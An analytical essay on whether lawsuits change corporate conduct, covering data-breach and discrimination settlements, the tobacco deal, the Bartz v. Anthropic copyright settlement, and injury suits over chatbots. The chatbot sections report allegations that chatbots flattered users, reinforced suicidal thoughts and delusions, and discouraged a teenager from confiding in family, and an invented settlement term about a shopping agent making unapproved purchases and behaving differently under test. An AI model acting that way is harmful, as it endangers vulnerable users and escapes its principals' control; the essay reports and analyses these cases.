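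Plaintiffs almost never take these claims to trial. Financier Worldwide's *Settlement trends in data breach litigation* reports that the same study found only two data-breach cases that had gone to trial. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or a court had certified a class.

A company can also promise compensation that few people will collect. After hackers stole records on about 79 million people from the health insurer Anthem, only 6,809 class members, fewer than one in 10,000 of those affected, asked to be reimbursed for expenses, according to an article on Mondaq. Defendants take such low numbers as a sign that breaches seldom hurt anyone, but people may also file few claims because it is hard to prove which breach led to a particular fraud.

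Claims rates are low even when people need less proof. In the FTC study, the median settlement that required a claim form drew claims from 9% of those notified. The average weighted by the number of people notified was only 4%, because the largest settlements had lower claims rates. Mailed notices that included a claim form drew claims from about 10% of recipients, and emails from about 3%. Only about 40% of people the FTC showed sample emails understood what they had to do to get a refund. Larger payments did not noticeably raise the claims rate.

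Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies and has an interest in making class actions look bad, calculated that class members received on average 23% of the money in settlements that required claims. The rest went to lawyers, expenses and charities. Public Citizen (2019), which often supports class actions, concludes from similar numbers that settlements should pay class members automatically wherever possible, because most people who receive a check cash it. AI developers could do this for subscribers, whose names and payment records they already have.

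A settlement's deterrent effect depends less on how many people claim their money if the company has to pay a fixed sum. If unclaimed money goes back to the company, a promised $100 million may cost it only $4 million at a 4% claims rate. To prevent this, lawyers sometimes direct unclaimed money to charities, a practice known as *cy pres*.

Charity payments can create a conflict of their own. Google once agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a suit over passing people's search terms to the websites they clicked on. More than $5 million went to six universities and nonprofit groups, and more than $2 million to the lawyers. The estimated 129 million class members got none of the money. Google added explanations to three of its web pages and was free to continue the practice. The lawyers fairly argued that $5 million split among 129 million people comes to about four cents each. But if each claim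 is worth four cents, only a change in conduct could have benefited the class. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts in 2019 to reconsider standing, and the two sides later agreed on a deal that paid users.

Even a settlement that ends a practice can leave the company free to resume it. Facebook's Beacon feature told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. To settle a class action, Facebook shut Beacon down and put about $6.5 million into a new privacy foundation, with one of its executives on the board. The plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that nothing in the agreement would prevent Facebook from launching the same program under another name, as Chief Justice John Roberts noted in 2013. A similar settlement over a named AI model would constrain the developer even less, because the developer may retire that model within a year anyway.

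### Discrimination suits and outside monitors

Settlements in employment cases have gone further into how companies work. In 1996 Texaco, an oil company, settled a race discrimination class action for about $176 million after a recording of its executives became public. Unusually, the settlement included a task force with outside members, which oversaw the company's hiring and promotion for five years. Texaco had to follow the task force's recommendations unless a judge excused it. *Negotiating Enduring Corporate Change* (Cronin-Harris and White, 2005) treats the case as the model for later discrimination settlements. Coca-Cola's settlement in 2000 was larger, at $192.5 million, according to a former chair of Texaco's task force in a National Academies publication.

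A judge ended court supervision in January 2003 because Texaco had fulfilled the agreement, according to a case summary by Livingston (2008). Fulfilling the agreement does not by itself show that Black employees had a fairer chance of promotion.

Selmi (2003), in *The Price of Discrimination*, studied how discrimination class actions had changed practices at Texaco, Home Depot and the restaurant chain Denny's, and concluded that such cases rarely gave class members meaningful benefits. He also found that the suits and settlements generally had little effect on share prices, so even nine-figure sums were too small to deter large companies. In his view, these class actions had lost their public character and become private injury claims with little supervision. He proposed higher damages and public monitoring of settlements.

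Later research with more companies is more encouraging. *Under the Radar* (Knight, Dobbin and Kalev, 2022) followed 632 companies that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued between 1997 and 2006. It measured how the share of women and people of color among managers and professionals changed after cases in which the EEOC won some relief. The share tended to rise in the largest companies, especially at headquarters. In smaller companies it seldom rose, and some employees suffered retaliation.

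Knight and colleagues' explanation is that managers resent court orders, but that large companies have investors, reporters and activists watching them. They cite an earlier study by Hirsh and Cha, which found that share prices dipped after discrimination suits against 107 large companies. That finding conflicts with Selmi's result. Most of the suits in Knight and colleagues' study were brought by an agency and not by private classes, so the study can't settle how well class actions work. The outcome it measured is still better evidence than a judge's finding that a company obeyed its agreement.

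Frontier AI developers are among the most visible companies, which is a reason for optimism. The headquarters result is less encouraging because, if companies make changes mainly where outsiders will see them, a developer might fix its public chatbot but not the models it uses internally.

Levit (2008), in *Megacases, Diversity and the Elusive Goal of Workplace Reform*, compared several major discrimination settlements, including those at Texaco, Home Depot and Coca-Cola. She concluded that they work best when the company accepts the goal and makes particular people accountable for reaching it. The first condition is a problem when suing an unwilling company, because lawyers can negotiate who will be accountable but not whether the company sincerely accepts the goal.

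### What the states won from tobacco companies

The states' 1998 tobacco settlement is the best-known example of litigation that changed an industry's conduct. Forty-six states had sued or threatened to sue over the cost of treating sick smokers. The largest manufacturers agreed to pay them about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, promised not to target young people, and closed their main lobbying group.

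The states could take violations to court, and some did. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for advertising in magazines with many teenage readers. An appeals court agreed that the company had violated the settlement but told the judge to reconsider the amount of the fine.

The tobacco companies obeyed the specific bans but spent more on marketing that the settlement did not restrict. Their marketing budgets rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to about $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly for price discounts. Smoking among high school students still fell from about 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. Higher prices probably explain a good part of the decline, since manufacturers raised them by 45 cents a pack almost immediately to pay for the settlement. Taxes and anti-smoking campaigns also helped.

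A year earlier, a private class of flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke settled with the tobacco industry for $300 million, which went to a medical research foundation. The flight attendants received no money themselves but kept the right to sue individually for compensation. The settlement included none of the limits on cigarette marketing that came later.

### What separates strong terms from weak ones

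The settlements that changed conduct gave the company a specific duty. It is much easier to check whether a cigarette advertisement contains a cartoon than whether TikTok's users really agreed to anything. But a company can comply exactly with a specific duty and shift its effort to whatever the agreement leaves out, as the tobacco companies' discounts show. The duty therefore also needs a measurable outcome. After a 2017 breach, Equifax agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years and to let outside assessors check its program. The spending is easy to verify, but it is an input, whereas an outcome would be something like the number of known security flaws that remain open after 30 days.

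A settlement also needs an outside monitor, because class members are scattered and their lawyers move on once a judge has approved their fee. Texaco had a task force and the tobacco companies had state attorneys general, but nobody was responsible for checking whether Trulia's disclosures helped anyone. The settlement also needs a deadline, so the monitor knows when to judge the company, and an end date, so everyone knows how long the duty lasts. Without an automatic penalty, the monitor can only go back to court, where the company may argue for another year.

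A serious objection to copying these features is that they may not have caused the companies to change. Forty-six states had far more bargaining power than most private lawyers, and Texaco settled in the middle of a public scandal. Companies under enough pressure may both accept strict terms and reform themselves, and the employment research can't rule this out. But a written duty with a monitor can remain after the pressure fades.

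The two invented versions of a settlement term below show the difference. In both, subscribers have sued an AI developer because its shopping agent bought things without asking them.

A weak version might read:

> *(Invented)* The Company will use commercially reasonable efforts to reduce unapproved purchases by ShopAgent 3. Within a reasonable time, it will update its Terms of Service to say that the agent may make mistakes, and it will ask users to accept the updated terms.

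A strong version might read:

> *(Invented)* Within 90 days, and for three years after that, every agent the Company offers to consumers, under any name, will ask the user to approve each purchase. An auditor appointed by the Court and paid by the Company will test every new version on 10,000 tasks the Company has not seen, and will check a random sample of real purchases every quarter. If either check finds more than one unapproved purchase per 1,000, the Company will turn off purchasing within 48 hours and keep it off until the auditor confirms a fix. For each day it fails to do so, the Company will pay $500,000 into a fund for affected users. The auditor will publish all results.

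The developer could satisfy the weak version without changing the agent. The strong version covers renamed products because of what happened with Beacon, and it samples real purchases because an agent may behave differently in a test. It is still a compromise, because an agent that makes 10 million purchases a month could make 10,000 that nobody approved and stay within the limit.

A developer would probably pay extra to avoid a strict audit. This creates a conflict of interest for the class's lawyers if they earn a percentage of the settlement fund, because another $20 million in cash would raise their fee and a strict audit would not. To counter this, a judge could announce early in the case that part of the fee will depend on the auditor's first-year results.

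## What the $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement changed

*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the largest known copyright recovery in U.S. history, but the settlement puts few limits on Anthropic's future conduct. The case is still the best available test of whether a class action can change how a frontier developer behaves, because the judge quoted internal messages about how the company got its books and why it later changed its method.

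### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic was founded in January 2021, and early that year its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June he downloaded at least five million more files from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded another two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

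Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and told him to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licenses, then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them used, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages, while Anthropic kept the pirated files.

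In August 2024, six months after Turvey arrived, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued.

### The fair use ruling of June 2025

American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup applied this test separately to the different copies Anthropic had made.

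Alsup ruled that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. They argued that AI models would flood the market with competing works, but Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed.

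Anthropic couldn't excuse its pirated library as a step in training, because it had planned to keep the files "forever", including those it had decided never to train on. Buying a copy later would not undo the theft, though it might reduce the damages.

Anthropic's liability therefore depended on how it had obtained a book, not on using the book to train its models. The ruling left the authors with a strong piracy claim but almost no leverage over training.

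### Why Alsup could certify this class

The authors still had to show predominance, and Anthropic argued that identifying millions of books and their owners would overwhelm a trial. Alsup rejected that argument in July in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), largely because of Anthropic's own records.

When Mann downloaded LibGen, he also downloaded its catalog, which listed each file's title, author, ISBN (a number that identifies a particular edition) and hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). The same file always produces the same hash, so either side could check the catalog against the files Anthropic had downloaded. Anthropic's engineers had used similar records before downloading from PiLiMi. They compared its seven million books with the five million they already had, and took only the two million that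 were missing. Anthropic's expert pointed to errors in LibGen, but the reported errors came to about one for every 400 books.

Registration records linked those books to their owners. Alsup limited the class to books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. Courts presume that the facts on these registration certificates are true. If an author and a publisher both had rights in a book, they would share one award.

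Early registration also entitled every class member to statutory damages, so nobody had to prove how many sales a particular book had lost. A jury would choose an amount within a range set by law, based on factors such as whether Anthropic had acted willfully. Nothing suggested that Anthropic's state of mind had differed from one book to the next.

Anthropic warned of "ruinous" damages, since $150,000 for each of five million books would come to $750 billion. Judge Alsup answered that a court may not refuse to certify a class because the defendant might owe too much. Otherwise, he wrote, the more a defendant copied, the more easily it could escape liability.

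These requirements made the class workable but much smaller. The final list had 482,460 works, compared with about seven million pirated files. Some of the files were duplicates, but many authors got nothing because nobody had registered their books in time. Books3 had no catalog and some unhelpful filenames, such as "math", so Alsup excluded it. He also refused to certify a class for the scanned books.

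### How large the settlement is

Anthropic had asked a federal appeals court to review the class certification, and the request was still pending when the two sides agreed on terms in August 2025. The table shows what Anthropic could have owed for the works on the final list.

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum if Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair use | $200 | $96 million |
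| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls the case "bet-the-company" litigation, which explains why Anthropic settled after winning on the training claim. If Anthropic were certain to lose and the jury would award either $750 or $150,000 per work, a 1.6% chance of the higher figure would make the expected award $1.5 billion.

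Critics think the sum was too small to matter. *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump* (Furlong, 2025) points out that Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in the week the two sides proposed the settlement. The settlement was 0.8% of that valuation and is less than 0.2% of the $965 billion valuation in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026).

However, deterrence depends on whether breaking the law costs more than obeying it, not on a company's total value. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Bloomberg that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*). At that price, seven million copies would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Assuming no other costs, piracy would have been worthwhile only if Anthropic had put its chance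 of paying such a settlement below about 9%.

That calculation leaves out the value of speed. Anthropic got its library through piracy in 2021 and 2022, when it was a new company, and began buying and scanning books only in 2024. If the head start contributed even 1% of a $965 billion valuation, it was worth more than six times the settlement. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it did, since the company might have been able to buy the books almost as quickly.

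### Who gets the money

Alsup initially declined to approve the settlement but granted preliminary approval later in September 2025. He has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

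The median claims rate in the FTC's study of consumer settlements was 9%, but the FTC counted people, whereas the Anthropic rate counts books, and a claim from either the author or the publisher is enough. Publishers could also claim thousands of titles each. The list includes 14,087 from Bloomsbury, which could receive about $21 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. By default, the author and publisher split each payment equally if the publishing contract is still in force, and many authors resent that. The claims rate doesn't affect what Anthropic pays, because unclaimed money does not go back to the company.

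The class's lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later reduced the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101,561,111, nearly 6.8% of the fund. She multiplied the lawyers' hours by their hourly rates to get $27.1 million, then multiplied that by 3.75 to reflect the risk, the difficulty and the result. The award comes to about $2,950 an hour for 34,382 hours, more than a third of which are projected future work. She is withholding a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money reached the class. She also cut the payments to the three named plaintiffs from the requested $50,000 each to $15,000.

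Paying the lawyers for their hours gives them less incentive to prefer cash to changes in conduct, because the judge can reward both. But it also gives them less reason to hold out for a bigger fund. Martínez-Olguín wrote that her method suited the case even though the lawyers had used discovery to enlarge the class.

After fees, expenses and reserves, about $1.38 billion remains. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that this comes to $3,127 for each work claimed. That is slightly more than the gross figure of $3,109 per listed work, because nobody filed claims for 8.7% of the listed works.

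Writer Beware reported three appeals by September 2, 2026. Two, filed by law firms not appointed to represent the class, concern fees. The third came from a class member who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. She filed it in the wrong form, and a notice on the docket told her to refile. An appeal against the settlement itself could delay payments substantially, because the agreement takes effect only once such appeals end. Anthropic paid $450 million on August 19 and owes another installment by September 25, 2027, or sooner if it raises enough new funding, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

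### What Anthropic must do

Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies made from them, except what the law requires it to preserve, such as evidence for other lawsuits. The requirement does not mention Books3. It changes Anthropic's practice, because Alsup had found that hundreds of engineers could use the library and that Anthropic saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". The loss was probably small, however, since Anthropic had already bought millions of replacements.

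Several class members asked for licensing schemes, credit for sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of AI models, and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder."

After the June ruling, most of them would also have been hard to win at trial, because a judge who considers training lawful has little reason to order a company to delete the resulting model. Anthropic also stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of both collections, so if the statement is accurate, Anthropic never released those models commercially. The statement doesn't cover Books3.

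In return, the class gave up its claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied the listed works, including for training. Members can still sue over anything Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025, which would include any new piracy of the same books. Owners of unlisted books kept all their claims. Furlong quotes Alsup's early remark that Anthropic would get "a clean bill of health going forward", but the release Alsup later approved is narrower.

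The settlement relies on that threat to prevent a repeat. The court can enforce the agreement, but the approval order does not provide for an auditor to check where Anthropic gets its data in the future.

### Whether developers now get their data differently

Anthropic started buying books before the authors sued, so their lawsuit can't have caused that decision, although the fear of lawsuits may have. Other authors had already sued OpenAI over training in 2023, and Anthropic gave "legal reasons" for its doubts about pirated books. This is unusually direct evidence of general deterrence because it comes from the company's own messages rather than a statistical comparison.

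Other causes probably contributed. The authorities were shutting down pirate libraries, and the FBI had closed Z-Library, the site PiLiMi was copied from. Anthropic could also afford "many millions of dollars" of books in 2024, but perhaps not in its first year. Commercial reasons also help explain how much it bought. Its models suffered a "performance hit" after it stopped training on pirated copies, according to the *Order on Class Certification*, and it wanted replacements at least as good.

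Despite the legal threat, Anthropic bought used books instead of seeking licenses from authors, who earn nothing from used-book sales. The fair use ruling then approved this method. Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* notes that Anthropic could legally buy whole libraries and train on them without the copyright owners' consent. A developer's cheapest way to avoid another case like *Bartz* is to buy one copy of each book.

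There is less evidence about how the settlement affected Anthropic's rivals. Before the settlement, OpenAI and others had already signed multimillion-dollar licensing deals with publishers, partly to avoid lawsuits. Bloomberg Government reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had disclosed no such deals. In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Andrews describes the case as a warning to companies that cannot trace where their data came from. The warning is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any company deleted a pirated library because of the case.

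In *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes*, Lou (2026) argues that the settlement helps create a market for training licenses. Developers often say that no such market could work because there are too many owners to negotiate with. A payment of $3,000 per book gives other authors a price to cite when they argue that unlicensed training deprives them of real income, which counts against fair use.

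Lou presents this as a hypothesis, and the settlement gives it little support. Anthropic paid $3,000 to end a claim for past piracy and received no license for future training, so the figure is weak evidence of what a license is worth. Alsup also assumed that a licensing market could develop and still held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to control it. Other judges may disagree, since a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind them.

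Anthropic's legal position has not changed. *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that after the final approval, the company's deputy general counsel again said that training on books is fair use. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a planned public share sale defends both acquiring and using training data as fair use. The prospectus also warns investors that courts may decide otherwise.

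### A price for the past or a warning to others

Furlong sees the settlement as a cost of doing business that did not change Anthropic's products or business model. Andrea Bartz sees it as a message to AI companies that "You are not above the law", according to her court declaration, quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) also describes it as a powerful message to developers, though the firm represented the class and had to justify its fee.

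The settlement gives developers a strong reason not to download pirate libraries, because Anthropic paid about $3,100 for each registered book it could have bought for $20. But it gives them no reason to stop training on books they have bought, to pay authors for a license or to change what their models do. It also makes piracy look cheaper for works that nobody registered, including much of what people post online.

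The threat to other developers depends on whether more judges certify classes. White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025) counted around 47 copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025, and described courts as historically skeptical of class actions over intellectual property. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 139 by the end of August 2026. Lawsuits often concern copying from years earlier, and a $1.5 billion settlement attracts lawyers, so the increase doesn't show that piracy continued. But the class in the Anthropic case is still the only one certified in the main class suits against frontier developers. Authors suing a company that downloaded the same libraries could reuse that case's method of matching catalogs to copyright registrations.

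Only 350 class members opted out in time, but 100 authors and publishers who left the class are now suing Anthropic over nearly 500 works, according to Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*. Alsup had predicted that there would probably be no lawsuits without a class, which was too pessimistic for these owners. They gave up roughly $1.6 million in total, at $3,127 per work, and could win about $75 million at the statutory maximum. Because they are suing after Alsup's ruling and the discovery in *Bartz*, they avoid much of the expense of litigating. They have also named Amodei and Mann as defendants, so a jury could make the two founders pay damages themselves.

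## What injury suits over chatbots have changed

Anthropic could settle its copyright case without changing anything Claude does. The suits that bear directly on product safety come from people who blame a chatbot for a death, a breakdown or an attack, and almost none of them are class actions. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Four were individual injury suits, and the fifth was a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

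### Why families sue one at a time

Causation is the main obstacle to a damages class, but families also have less need for one. A claim over a child's death can be worth millions of dollars, enough to pay for lawyers and experts, and a family that sues alone decides for itself whether to accept a settlement offer.

A class might also combine people whose interests conflict. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement of asbestos claims, partly because people already ill wanted generous immediate payments, while people who might fall ill later needed the money to last. Bereaved parents and users with milder injuries could have a similar conflict.

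Coordinating separate suits provides some of the savings of a class action. The dozen suits over ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that California coordinated in February 2026 share questions of law and fact, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs. Their lawyers can question OpenAI's engineers once instead of twelve times. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers whom a family never hired may therefore run much of its case, as in a class action, but they can't settle it without the family's consent.

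The drawback of individual suits is that nobody represents users who haven't sued. A class settlement needs public terms and a judge's approval, whereas a company can usually pay one family in secret and promise nothing about its product. Partly for this reason, Frances dismisses individual suits as a nuisance, and calls the payouts "chump change" for such rich companies. That is probably true of any single suit, but chatbot companies have changed their products several times since the first families sued, and the timing suggests that the suits were part of the reason.

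### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output is speech

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

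Her lawyers relied on product liability law, which can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was careful. The defect can be in the design or in a failure to warn users of a danger. Both theories require a product, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically regarded software as a service.

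Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction will be hard to apply, because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through its words. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, she also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly helping to develop the technology. Futurism reported that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

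Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. The free speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have for decades used the amendment to bar similar claims against other media. Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output as speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes the ruling, and the two findings are hard to reconcile, since users can hardly have a right to receive the output as speech if it turns out not to be speech.

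Neither ruling binds other judges, and because Garcia settled, no appeals court will review them. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, and the court dismissed her case in October. The companies have not published the terms, so outsiders can't check whether Character.AI promised to change its product. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that Conway's decision would lead lawyers to bring more cases, and they have, mostly against OpenAI.

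Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT brought up suicide far more often than Adam did and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that the conversations continued while OpenAI's warnings about self-harm on his account increased tenfold, according to *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers.

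OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides' accounts could be accurate, and a jury would have to read Adam's own chats and medical history to weigh them. The claim that OpenAI failed to act on warnings would be better suited to a class seeking an injunction, if the company had a general policy of letting flagged conversations continue.

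Later complaints follow a common pattern. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued over her daughter Alice's death, claiming defective design and failure to warn, according to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). She pleads each theory twice, once as strict product liability and once as negligence. If a judge decides ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the negligence claims can survive, although she would then have to prove OpenAI was careless.

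The range of injuries has also widened. Parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause that suit because it overlapped with a case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News.

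### What the companies changed, and when

The table compares product changes with the lawsuits and other pressures of the same months. The last column estimates how much credit litigation deserves.

| Date | Change | Other events | Credit to litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide prevention resources | Garcia sues the same day | Moderate |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls | Two Texas families sue and Texas opens an investigation that week | Moderate |
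| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much | Users complain publicly, but no family has sued OpenAI yet | None |
| August 2025 | Meta trains its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters reveals Meta's internal chatbot rules and a senator opens an inquiry | Weak |
| September 2025 | OpenAI releases parental controls | The Raines have sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | Strong |
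| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families have sued, California has passed SB 243 and senators have proposed banning AI companions for minors | Moderate |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating which ChatGPT users are minors | SB 243 takes effect, two months after seven more suits against OpenAI | Moderate |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | New Mexico's child safety case against Meta is about to go to trial | Moderate |
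| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A court coordinates the suits over GPT-4o, which few users still choose | Weak |
| April 2026 | OpenAI keeps an alleged stalker's account suspended | A judge orders it to | Certain, for one account |

Lawsuits deserve the most credit for OpenAI's parental controls. The company promised them on the day the Raines sued and released them about a month later. It had probably been working on some of this already, but the suit best explains the date. The Raines had asked the court for parental controls, age checks, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Within five months OpenAI had introduced its own versions of the first two. It did not volunteer for the audits, which would have let an outsider judge whether the other measures worked.

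OpenAI also took a legal risk by acting so soon. The lawyer Dov Grunschlag told Frances that courts generally exclude evidence of later safety improvements, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule doesn't cover strict product liability, one of the main theories in the ChatGPT cases. Jurors may therefore hear about the new controls and wonder why OpenAI hadn't introduced them earlier. OpenAI evidently worried more about further injuries, lawsuits or bad publicity than about this risk.

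Character.AI's limit on minors matters more, because it removed the main product from the users whose parents were suing. It is also harder to attribute to the lawsuits, since the company announced it a day after senators proposed their ban and about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243. But the lawsuits helped create that political pressure. Garcia (2025) testified in the Senate in September 2025 and attached court papers from her case, including Character.AI's motion to dismiss it. Treating the hearing as a separate cause would therefore understate the lawsuits' effect.

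The evidence that lawsuits led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o is weak. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it when paying users protested. When it finally retired the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to protests a second time.

The stalking case produced the only court-ordered change in the table. A woman claimed that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

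Most of the other changes protect only minors, although adults are among the dead. Parental controls would not have helped Soelberg's mother, and they work only if parents know about them and teenagers don't open a second account. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI has had to show that its changes reduced the number of people hurt.

### What the social media trials produced

No chatbot case has yet produced a verdict that the two sides could use in settlement talks, so the nearest precedent is the litigation against social media companies. That litigation uses bellwether trials, in which courts try individual cases from a large group early to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

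In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a woman who used their platforms compulsively as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's $4.2 million share was trivial for the company, but 2,000 such verdicts would cost it $8.4 billion.

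The next case showed why such multiplication is risky. A Florida minor settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, but dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection and received nothing from the company, according to Daily Journal. A company that holds out or a plaintiff with a weak case can lower the apparent value of the thousands of cases that remain.

State attorneys general won more than the private plaintiffs. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how young people can use its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later that month Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, eight days into a trial over similar claims. The deal covers Facebook and Instagram. According to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026),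 Meta must:

- limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits
- stop notifications to them at night and during school hours
- hide the number of likes from them and remove cosmetic surgery filters
- respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours
- accept an independent auditor.

These duties are much stronger than anything OpenAI or Character.AI has volunteered. Meta says most of them last ten years, and an auditor can measure the response time. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta also has a year to reach set levels of accuracy in telling children, teenagers and adults apart. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states must apparently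 keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see them. The deal also does not restrict infinite scroll.

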